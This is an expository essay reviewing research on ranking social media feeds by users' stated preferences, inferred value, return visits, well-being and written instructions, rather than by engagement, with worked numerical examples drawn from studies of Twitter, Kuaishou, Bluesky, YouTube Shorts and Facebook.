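A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, as a chronological baseline. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from. They rated the emotions of the tweet's author and their own, and for political tweets they reported how the tweet made them feel about people on the left and right. For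 each tweet, they also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No".

Afterwards, the researchers built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that scored best on this last question, breaking ties at random. They also made a fourth version that broke ties against tweets expressing hostility toward the opposing political side.

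The table compares three of these timelines with the chronological one. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much participants' averages normally vary. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Difference from the chronological timeline | Twitter's engagement ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
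| Anger in the tweets | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility toward the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Twitter's algorithm showed participants angrier, more partisan and more hostile tweets than the chronological timeline did. Both timelines reflect participants' own choices of whom to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference. Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological timeline's, with averages of 0.53 and 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological timeline's.

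Ranking by stated preference raised that average to 0.89. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the tweets and to compute the average. They also had each participant's real answer for every tweet. A working platform would have to predict nearly all of them, so it would get only part of the gain. The effects on anger and happiness are more informative, since the researchers did not select tweets for either.

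The stated-preference timeline also had the side effect of showing readers fewer tweets from the other side, which was the main reason it was less partisan than Twitter's engagement timeline. It was less hostile mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both, making up 34 percent of the political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33 percent in the stated-preference one. The two timelines also didn't differ significantly in how they made people feel about either side. People evidently don't mind hostility much when it is aimed at their opponents, and some will request it if a platform asks what they want to see.

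Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. The difference suggests that people may favour their own race or religion partly out of habit, but that they still prefer their own political side after deliberating.

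The small pool of tweets may have made the side effect worse. Each participant had only about 20 to choose from, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them.

The fourth timeline reduced the side effect by penalising hostility. A tweet scored 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and lost half a point if it expressed hostility toward the opposing side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted therefore scored 0.5 and still ranked above a harmless one to which she was indifferent. The penalty only changed the order of tweets with the same answer, but it cut attacks on the user's opponents from 33 percent of political tweets to 17 percent. Users' average desire to see the tweets stayed at 0.90.

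The reduction did not lower stated preference because the question had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. If participants had rated each tweet out of 100, fewer would have tied, and the operator would have had to decide how much stated preference to give up to limit harm to others.

The study has other limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated the tweets one at a time in a paid survey that took about half an hour, and none of them used the rebuilt timelines. The results therefore show which tweets a stated-preference ranking would select and how people react to each one, but not how months of using such a feed would affect them.

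### Whether the answers are honest

A one-tap question in a private feed reduces the temptation to impress others, but users may still call an explainer worthwhile because they like to think of themselves as people who read explainers.

Li and colleagues checked Kuaishou's survey answers against behaviour. Users' other responses to a video, such as likes, were more positive than usual when they said they were satisfied with it, and less positive than usual when they said they were dissatisfied. This makes it unlikely that people were answering at random or mainly for show. But it doesn't show whether the survey or the behaviour is right when the two disagree, which is when a survey is most useful.

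Meta found that people sometimes like a post and then use the Show Less button to ask for fewer posts like it. A person who presses that button expects her feed to change, so she has a reason to mean it. But if users learn that their survey answers also affect their feeds, they might exaggerate those answers, as strategic users already do with their clicks.

### The cost in clicks

Companies may be reluctant to rank by stated preference if people then use their services less. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues measured one such drop in use. First, 898 people looked at 52 posts about news articles and rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the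 other 42.

Then 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of the 42 articles now and to save it for later. From these replies, the models predicted which of the ten remaining articles each participant would actually want most and which they would ideally want most. Some participants were recommended the first, some the second, and the rest a random article. Nobody asked the new participants about their ideals, so this was a small-scale version of the method platforms use.

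The researchers compared the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. Of those who got a recommendation based on their actual wants, 52 percent chose to read the article, against 40 percent of those whose recommendation was based on their ideals. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen.

| Average response | Actual wants | Ideal wants |
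|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the article (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The fall in clicks is large, but so is the gap in how much better off people felt. The promising results for a company are the differences in willingness to pay and to use the service again. These are also the least certain, because nobody actually paid or had the chance to come back, and the second difference is small. The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences differed on them, so both the fall in clicks and the benefits would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed.

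The predictions were only moderately good. In the training data, the article that a model ranked first was among a person's top three at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random guess. Compared with giving everyone the same popular article, personalising the recommendations raised ratings by nearly 7 points out of 100 for people's actual wants, but by only about 3 points for their ideals. The gain for ideals may have been smaller because people's ideals are more alike than their tastes, or because some people gave the answer that sounded respectable.

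Engagement rose at Kuaishou and Meta. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of Kuaishou's service, watch time rose by 0.56 and 0.46 percent, the satisfaction measure rose by 0.93 and 0.53 percent, and the dissatisfaction measure fell by 0.65 and 1.13 percent.

The results probably differ partly because the studies asked different questions. The companies asked whether a video was satisfying or matched the user's interests, which is close to asking what users actually want, while Khambatta and colleagues asked what users would ideally want. Both companies also kept engagement in their ranking objective, so neither tested what happens when engagement loses most of its weight. Companies are also more likely to publish tests that went well.

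A seven-day test can't establish that the longer watch time is a sign of sustained value to users, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. Sessions can get longer because people value the feed more or because they find it harder to stop, as the model of the user with two selves showed.

### One answer at one moment

Kuaishou can show its question after as little as seven seconds of a video. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to know how people experience a video while watching it. But such a quick answer may involve no more thought than a like.

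Khambatta and colleagues found some evidence that such judgments last at least a few minutes. Before reading anything, people whose recommendations were based on their ideals rated how much better off they expected to be 0.69 points higher than the other group did. After they had read the article, the gap was 0.71 points. The researchers did not ask them again the next day.

Questions about single items also don't measure the combined effect of those items. Someone could truthfully say she was satisfied with each of 40 clips and still regret the hour she spent watching them. The platform would learn about that regret only if it asked her about the whole session, or asked her later.

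## Long-run satisfaction and well-being as targets

Some researchers want recommenders to keep learning from behaviour, because data on it is plentiful, but to treat it as evidence of something clicks don't directly measure, such as whether an item was worth seeing or whether the user's life is going better. Each proposal needs a way to infer the hidden quantity from behaviour, and most of the difficulties lie in that inference.

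### Value as a hidden variable

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value much as psychologists treat personality, as something they can't observe but can infer from what people do. In the paper's model, each item has a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise. Clicks and replies are noisy signs of V. The platform's objective is the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did, rather than a weighted sum of behaviours.

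Behaviour alone can't determine what V means, because the same clicks fit many accounts of what people value. The method therefore needs an *anchor*, a behaviour whose link to value the designer is willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, the researchers chose pressing the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it for something they value.

Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications about tweets, and users click on 3,500 of them and press "See less often" on 400. The designer assumes that users value half of the 10,000, an assumption that mainly affects the scale of the scores. Under the anchor assumption, the 400 all come from the 5,000 that users don't value. If users clicked on 80 of the 400, or 20 percent, they probably clicked on about 20 percent of the 5,000, or 1,000. The other 2,500 clicks must then have been on notifications they valued, so the chance that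 users valued a notification they clicked on is 2,500/3,500, or 0.71.

The anchor can also show what a reply means. Suppose users replied to 700 of the 3,500 tweets they clicked on, but to only 5 percent of the clicked tweets on which they also pressed the button. Then about 50 replies went to unvalued tweets and 650 to valued ones.

| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the tweet |
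|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 0.50 |
| Did not click | 0.38 |
| Clicked | 0.71 |
| Clicked and replied | 0.93 |
| Clicked, then pressed "See less often" | 0 |

This calculation works only if the 400 are typical of everything users don't value. People often have to open a tweet before they know they want fewer like it. If users had clicked on 240 of the 400, the same arithmetic would give 3,000 unvalued clicks and 500 valued ones, and a click would lower the estimate to 0.14.

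Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the model to three days of Twitter data. Without accounting for it, they estimated the chance that a user valued an item they clicked at 0.32, below the starting point of 0.5. When they let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked, the estimate rose to 0.65 for a click and 0.93 for a reply.

This correction requires a separate estimate of how often people click on things they don't value. To get it, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. The estimate for a click therefore depends more on this assumption than on the anchor. The researchers call this step a heuristic, and acknowledge that if Twitter's algorithm had been selecting for clicks, its notifications could attract more clicks without being more valuable.

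The model can learn that the same behaviour means different things in different situations. When a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the model's estimate was 0.91. When she was already in the app when she clicked, the estimate for the same long stay was only 0.64, since the notification probably hadn't caused it. A simple weighted sum would give both stays the same credit.

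The researchers checked whether the estimates looked sensible, but not whether they matched what users said they valued. The high figure for replies is questionable, given the evidence that people reply to posts that anger them. The anchor can't detect dislike that users don't express, and someone absorbed in a quarrel may never press "See less often".

### When engagement is too coarse

Engagement can also miss value because it records that someone chose an item, but not how much good it did her. Suppose a streaming service shows each user two films an evening. A popular film has a 0.6 chance of appealing to any user and is worth 1 to her if she watches it. A niche film has the same chance of appealing to the 5 percent of users who are fans, but is worth 10 to a fan who watches it. Nobody else watches it, and the service doesn't know who the fans are.

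If the service always shows two popular films, each user watches one on 84 percent of evenings. Over 100 evenings, that is 84 films with a total value of 84. The service could find the fans of niche films by showing some, but those fans would watch no more films than before, so a service that maximises engagement gains nothing by looking for them, however far ahead it plans.

Suppose the service shows one film of each kind for the first five evenings, and from then on shows two niche films to anyone who has picked one. This identifies 99 percent of the fans. Average viewing falls from 84 films to about 83, but average value rises to about 120. Maximising engagement therefore avoids a 1.4 percent fall in viewing but loses 30 percent of that value.

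The search does users little harm because a popular film is always available alongside the niche one. If the service showed only the niche film, most users would have nothing they wanted to watch on each trial evening. The service also has to suspect in advance that niche films are worth far more to their fans, because viewing data can identify the fans but can't provide the figure of 10.

### When people come back

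A user can keep scrolling during a session without deciding to, but opening the app again the next day is more likely to be a conscious choice. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to infer the value of a session from when the user returns. It builds on the model of the user with two selves, but allows her to visit more or less often instead of only staying or quitting.

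In their model, each past session raises the rate at which the user returns. The increase at time *t* after a session is

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t).

Here a₁ measures how much the session left the user wanting more, and a₂ measures how useful it was. The impulse to return fades at rate b₁, and the effect of usefulness fades at the slower rate b₂. The platform adds these effects from all past sessions to a constant base rate.

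We can compare two sessions using the rates from the researchers' simulations, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, with time in days. The moreish session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and the useful one has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

| Effect of one session | Moreish | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in return rate immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Increase in return rate one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Extra visits it directly causes in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

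Both sessions bring the user back equally often, so a platform has to look at the timing of returns, as well as their number, to tell the sessions apart. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily active users by making every session moreish enough to trigger another.

They prove that a platform with enough data can separate the two effects if the effects fade at different speeds and what the platform shows doesn't depend on the timing of the user's past visits. Real recommenders often break the second condition because they update the feed after each visit.

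The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions for a single artificial user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years. A real platform would probably have to combine data from similar users. In the simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by engagement achieved about half as much, even when moreishness and usefulness conflicted only slightly. But the researchers generated the data from their own model, so these results show only that the method works if the model is right.

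### What the user would have done instead

Whether a recommendation helps someone also depends on what she would otherwise have done. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two properties. *Enrichment* is what the user really wants from it, and *temptation* is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

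Temptation has more influence when λ is small. The options include something outside the platform, and the recommender is designed to maximise the enrichment of whatever the user ends up doing, on or off the platform.

Suppose a user with λ = 0.25 is choosing between one recommended video and an outside activity. The activity is online gambling on some evenings (enrichment 1, choice score 4.75) and studying for an exam on others (enrichment 9, choice score 4.5).

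| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment received if she could gamble | Enrichment received if she could study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.50 | 1 | 9 |
| Popular science | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a recommender can show a user a cat video, a popular science video or a lecture. If she would otherwise gamble, the best recommendation is popular science, because she would ignore the lecture and gamble. If she would otherwise study, the best recommendation is the lecture, because she will ignore it and study. Showing her more videos can also do harm, because she picks the cat video every time all three are on the screen.

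Anwar and colleagues estimate the two properties by comparing clicks with ratings. They assume that people think more about enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. The platform also needs data on how enriching the user's alternatives are, which they suggest collecting through short surveys.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, their recommender beat those based on clicks or ratings. They also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the data didn't show which films people had turned down, so they had to simulate the clicks. They assumed the ratings reflected only enrichment, so it remains unclear whether real users would be better off. The model is better suited to services such as Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

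Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings, where a user disappointed by a restaurant has also wasted a trip across town. They propose two rules for when a recommender should suggest an outing. Under the first, it does so only if the benefit is likely enough to outweigh the burden of travel. Under the second, it does so only if the outing's expected shortfall against the best available option is small. An outing worth 3 after accounting for travel passes the first rule but fails the second if the user could easily have had one worth 5. They also relied on simulation, since nobody can observe how the same evening would have gone without the recommendation.

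### Measuring well-being

Well-being covers more than satisfaction with a feed, since a person could enjoy every post while her friendships suffered. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe well-being as functioning well and judging one's own life and social life positively. They divide it into thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and a sense of identity and control.

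Governments already measure well-being to guide policy, and a standard from the engineering association IEEE collects many of the measures most relevant to AI. According to Stray and colleagues, these measures combine people's reports of how they feel ("I am tired") and what they did ("I went to work today") with statistics such as the unemployment rate.

A recommender can't easily use surveys of long-run satisfaction or well-being to rank posts. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees about 6,000 between two monthly surveys, and her answers also reflect her sleep, her job and her family. An experiment can average out these other influences, but it can miss small effects.

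A large platform can compare whole feeds by their effect on well-being, but it can't score individual posts that way. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new ranking system raises the average by 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, an A/B test would need about 25,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If a single post had one hundredth of that effect, the test would need 256 million people in each group. Even whole-feed effects may be hard to find. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested less divisive feeds, found no significant effect on well-being.

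Platforms have instead used substitutes that they can measure for each item. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it treated as a sign of well-being. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that no results had appeared on whether the changes made people better off. They also describe how researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica improved the well-being of a health app's users by matching suggested activities to their personalities. Such an app can improve well-being more directly than a feed can, because it suggests activities such as seeing friends rather than showing posts about them.

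### A user who returns every night and regrets it

A user might open an app at ten every night, scroll for an hour and wish afterwards that she had gone to bed. She reads posts slowly and sometimes replies. By the anchor method, she would appear to value most of what she sees, since on Twitter the method gave a tweet that held a user's attention for more than 12 seconds a 0.95 chance of being valued. She could press "See less often" to get fewer posts of one kind, but her problem is how much time she spends on the app.

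Return visits are no better a guide. The model treats any lasting tendency to return as a sign of usefulness, so it could easily count a user's habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with her experience. When they made the effects of moreishness and usefulness fade at the same speed, their estimates of what the user found moreish and useful were very inaccurate.

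The temptation model could handle her case, but only if the platform knew that she would otherwise be sleeping and that she valued sleep more than the clips. The platform would probably have to ask her. A survey about her month could also reveal the regret, although some people may report regret because they think they ought to feel it. To find out whether a feed causes the problem, the platform could give a random group of users a feed that stops after half an hour, then ask them and users with the normal feed how they feel about the time they spent.

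### Whether long-term value is just retention

Denton and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue that most attempts to optimise long-term value measure it by retention or sustained engagement, and that this can fail to reduce problems such as addiction and weaker relationships, or even make them worse. Their paper is mainly about AI chatbots and uses recommenders as a cautionary example.

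*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, approximates "long-term user value" with rewards based on what users do soon after a recommendation. One reward adds up later actions in the session, such as saving a post or clicking through to a website and staying there, giving less weight to more distant ones. Another penalises behaviour that tends to precede poor long-term outcomes. The researchers looked for near-term behaviour that predicts whether people return, so the system takes more account of long-term use than one that maximises clicks. But these rewards would not distinguish users who are glad they returned from users who regret it.

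The best defence of retention is that it still favours better content than clicks do. Practitioners at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) said that deliberate acts, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, matter more for retention than quick ones. YouTube reported that after it added watch time to its objective in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later rose. Agarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to stay with services they find useful. A company also has a commercial reason to pursue retention, whereas pursuing well-being may reduce its revenue.

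This is a good argument for preferring retention to clicks, but it supports retention as a measure of well-being only for people who would leave if the service stopped doing them good. That may describe most users. But a system that maximises retention also gains from strengthening the habits of everyone else, which could weaken the correlation between retention and well-being. A platform could check for this by regularly asking its most frequent visitors whether they are glad they came. If retention rises while their answers get worse, the platform is keeping people who would rather be somewhere else.

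## Ranking a whole feed by the values and instructions a user states

When a user rates a post, she judges something already on her screen. She can also say what she wants from the feed as a whole, such as more science, less gossip or nothing about football. Such instructions cover posts she hasn't seen, including kinds the platform has never shown her, and they can specify how posts are mixed, such as never showing two political quarrels in a row.

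The platform has to order the posts, so it usually turns a user's stated values and instructions into a score for each post. This can lose some of what the user meant.

### Sliders for nineteen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a tool based on Schwartz's 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used in their study of X. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post along with its images and links, and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The tool then calculates

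score = Σ weight × strength of the value in the post

and sorts the posts by the result. Ties keep the order X gave them.

Suppose the user of the invented feed sets caring to 1, independent thought to 0.5 and power to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders at 0.

| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Independent thought (0.5) | Power (−0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's news | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Explainer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
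| Comic clip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Political quarrel | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The quarrel ranks last no matter how likely she is to reply to it, because the score doesn't include predicted engagement. Predicted engagement still helped determine which posts were available, since the tool re-ranks posts that X's algorithm has already selected.

The formula has some odd effects. A post that expresses four favoured values weakly, at 2 each, scores 8 and beats a post that expresses one of them as strongly as possible. The model also gives a 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A post that sneers at foreigners therefore gets the same tolerance score as a cake recipe, and turning tolerance up to 1 won't rank it below the recipe.

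The model's scores are about as reliable as one person's. Across 4,562 posts, they differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while individual raters differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts from their own For You feed. One was in X's order and the other was ranked by a single value they held strongly. Asked which feed reflected that value more, participants were right 76.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They were right about 90 percent of the time when the value was caring, but only 47 percent of the time when it was avoiding upsetting others.

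In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to tell their own feed from X's engagement ranking. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those who moved more than one.

People may also recognise a feed without being glad to have it. Each participant used the tool in a single session, and the researchers say a longer study is needed to establish whether people would choose such a feed over the usual one. They also report that the order of the value-ranked posts was almost unrelated to X's order, with a correlation of 0.06, and conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a ranking that ignores engagement could easily differ from X's order whether or not users preferred it.

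Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.39 on average. This is a reason to let people set the sliders rather than infer the settings from a questionnaire.

### Instructions in plain language

Sliders can't express a condition, such as wanting posts about public safety only when they are political. A sentence can. El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe a tool that builds a feed from a written description. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, and has four stages:

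1. Planning: a language model reads the description and suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and searches, along with lists of what to include and what to limit. The user can edit all of these.
2. Sourcing: the system collects up to 100 posts from the past four days from each source, then checks for new ones every half hour.
3. Curating: a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's lists. Posts she strongly prefers get 8 to 10 and posts she wants less often get 1 or 2. The system removes any post that scores 0.
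4. Ranking: the system combines relevance, recency and popularity, using weights from a preset the user picks.

The ranking stage uses a *weighted Borda count*, which depends only on a post's place in each of the three orderings. Suppose the user asks for explainers and friends' news but no party quarrels. The post about a quarrel scores 0 and is removed, which leaves three posts. First place in an ordering then earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The table applies two invented sets of weights.

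| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Friend's news | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Comic clip | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The second set of weights puts the comic clip first, though she never asked for it. Bonsai measures popularity by likes, reposts and replies, so when a user picks a preset that favours popular posts, other people's engagement again influences how her feed is ranked.

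Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. All but one of the users were academics, so they were probably better than most people at writing instructions. Seven annotators checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70 percent of the posts relevant, 16 percent irrelevant, and another 7 percent to be things the user had asked to exclude.

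Some participants were relieved that their clicks no longer counted. One said they could now use a like or a reply just to respond to a post, without affecting what the feed showed next. Others had followed colleagues out of politeness and no longer had to fill their feeds with those colleagues' posts. Users who strategically hold back clicks would have less reason to do so in a feed like this.

But building the feeds took work. Four participants put in a lot of effort and thought it was worthwhile. Five made small changes and stopped when the feed was good enough. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up or built another. One participant wanted both more control and "to continue to be lazy".

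Some participants found it hard to write down what they wanted. One couldn't describe their own sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a war but felt it was wrong to say so, since the people living through it couldn't tune it out. Bonsai also accepted requests it couldn't carry out. One participant asked for people in their area. Bonsai had no location data but built a feed anyway, and the participant found all the strangers in it overwhelming. When this happens, users can't easily tell whether they worded the request badly or asked for something impossible.

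### Asking people while they scroll

People may also forget that they gave an instruction. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to prevent this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write preferences marked "See More" or "Avoid", and the extension compares each upcoming video with them. If the match is unclear, it asks the user. If she dislikes a video, it may suggest a new preference.

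YouTube's algorithm responds to behaviour, so Compass simulates behaviour that matches the user's stated wishes. When fewer than 6 percent of the videos in the past 48 hours match a See More preference, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If that isn't enough, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It deletes videos that match an Avoid preference before the user reaches them.

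Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days. Another seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to update their preferences and restart the simulation themselves. Everyone could do up to five half-hour sessions.

| Average per person | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a See More preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
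| Edits to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Simulations run in the background | 21.5 | 5.9 |

A trial with 15 people can detect only a large difference. This one was large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.009 for the share of videos and 0.001 for watch time), but its size is much less certain. The averages and the spread between participants give a rough 95 percent interval of about 10 to 48 points for the 29-point gap in wanted videos.

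A larger sample would not have shown which part of Compass caused the gap. Compass prompted people to reflect, ran simulations automatically and inserted videos, while the other group got only simulations, and only when they created a preference or asked for one. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the automatic simulation. The prompts probably explain the edits to preferences, since 73 of the 92 edits were made inside the feed. To test whether reflection improved the feed, the study would have needed a third group with automatic simulation and no prompts.

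A video counts as "wanted" here if it matched a preference the user had written, whether or not she was glad to have watched it. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The amount of unwanted content people saw also did not differ significantly. Both versions deleted videos that matched Avoid requests, so this result doesn't mean that those requests failed.

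The participants came through personal connections at a university, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also asked participants to keep their other YouTube viewing off the account. Normally that viewing would keep moving the feed away from the stated preferences, so Compass would have more to correct.

### Meta's controls

Meta can change its ranking directly, without imitating its users. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) introduces a Facebook page where people add and manage topics they want to see in Feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask why, and they can answer in their own words. Meta says recommendations then change within the same session. ETV Bharat's *Your Algorithm* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 October 2026.

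Meta had already brought related controls to its other apps. Instagram has its own Your Algorithm, and Threads has a feature called Dear Algo. In *Tired of AI slop?*, Kumari (2026) describes Dear Algo as another way to tell the platform what to show more or less of.

Facebook uses written requests alongside behavioural data. Meta says it combines the text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", which includes likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. Kumari points out that users can influence the recommendations, but Facebook's ranking systems still determine what appears.

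The announcement doesn't give the weight of a written request relative to those signals, or how long it lasts. Without the weight, nobody outside the company can predict what happens when a request conflicts with later behaviour. The announcement also gives no usage figures. Practitioners reported low usage in 2020, but that was for older and clumsier settings, and a question under a post might get far more answers. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its feed stays much the same.

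### How far ahead a user has to look

Where no such control exists, a user can steer the feed only by refusing things she would otherwise watch. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. The user has the same two selves as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and the reflective one decides whether to open each item. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and infers what kind of user she is from what she opens.

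Suppose there are two kinds of item. The tempting kind holds everyone for longer, but the rewarding kind is worth more to this user. If most other people prefer the tempting kind, the algorithm will show her that first. She can open it every time and receive its value, r, at each step. Or she can refuse it once and get nothing at that step. People who prefer tempting items never refuse them, so one refusal is enough to identify her, and from then on the algorithm shows her rewarding items worth R each. If she values each step at γ times the one before, the two plans are worth

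always open: r / (1 − γ)

refuse once: γR / (1 − γ)

Refusing is better when γ is greater than r/R. Shirali restates this condition in terms of a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future recommendations taken into account. The horizon must be longer than R/(R − r).

If a rewarding item is worth 10 to a user and a tempting one 5, she has to look more than two recommendations ahead. If the tempting one is worth 8, she has to look more than five ahead, and if it is worth 9, more than ten. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the rewarding one, which is also when she loses least by giving in. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead opens everything, and the losses add up for as long as she uses the service. If enough other people share her taste, the algorithm shows her rewarding items from the start and she doesn't have to refuse anything,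 so the burden falls mainly on people with less common tastes.

A button for signalling disinterest can shorten the horizon she needs. Suppose pressing it takes effort that lowers her payoff by 1. She can now press the button and still open the tempting item some of the time, as long as the algorithm would gain more by showing her the rewarding one. If tempting items hold her for ten minutes and rewarding ones for five, she can open the tempting item just under half the time. With r at 8, she gets about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 at the first step instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

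The button helps least with the tempting content that is hardest to stop watching. If the content held her for 50 minutes instead of ten, she could open it only one time in ten, which is worth 0.8 to her, less than the effort of pressing the button.

Shirali's results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has correctly worked out users' strategies. Bonsai's users could see and edit their own settings but still struggled to tell what effect each change would have.

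The model also implies that any control Meta or another company adds can fail. If a user presses the button but still opens the tempting item every time, an algorithm that maximises engagement does best by continuing to show it to her. This is true even if the algorithm interprets her request correctly, because the request doesn't change which items she opens.

### Asking for less of a topic and then watching it

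Suppose a user writes "less celebrity gossip" on Sunday. On Monday night she comes across four gossip clips and watches each one to the end.

Behaviour can override her request without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Suppose the platform ranks clips by the predicted chance that she will finish them, and responds to her request by subtracting 0.3 from the score of every gossip clip. On Sunday gossip has a predicted chance of 0.7, so it scores 0.4 and ranks below a cookery clip at 0.5. After Monday night the prediction rises to 0.85, so gossip scores 0.55 and ranks above the cookery clip, even though the platform is still subtracting 0.3. Two of Bonsai's participants had a similar complaint, that they had asked Twitter or Bluesky to show less of something and it kept appearing. It isn't clear from their complaints whether they had kept watching it.

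Behaviour can be a reason to override a stated request, because people change their minds and write requests that are broader than they mean. A user who asked for less gossip may have been sick of one particular scandal. But watching gossip clips is weak evidence that she has changed her mind, because people often ask for less of something precisely because they keep watching it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that she no longer wants less gossip, and that she finishes a gossip clip 80 percent of the time if she has changed her mind and 60 percent of the time if she hasn't. After four finished clips, the chance that she has changed her mind is only 26 percent. Searching for gossip is stronger evidence because it is deliberate. If she would search for a gossip story on 20 percent of evenings after changing her mind, but on only 2 percent otherwise, a single search raises the chance from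 10 percent to 53 percent.

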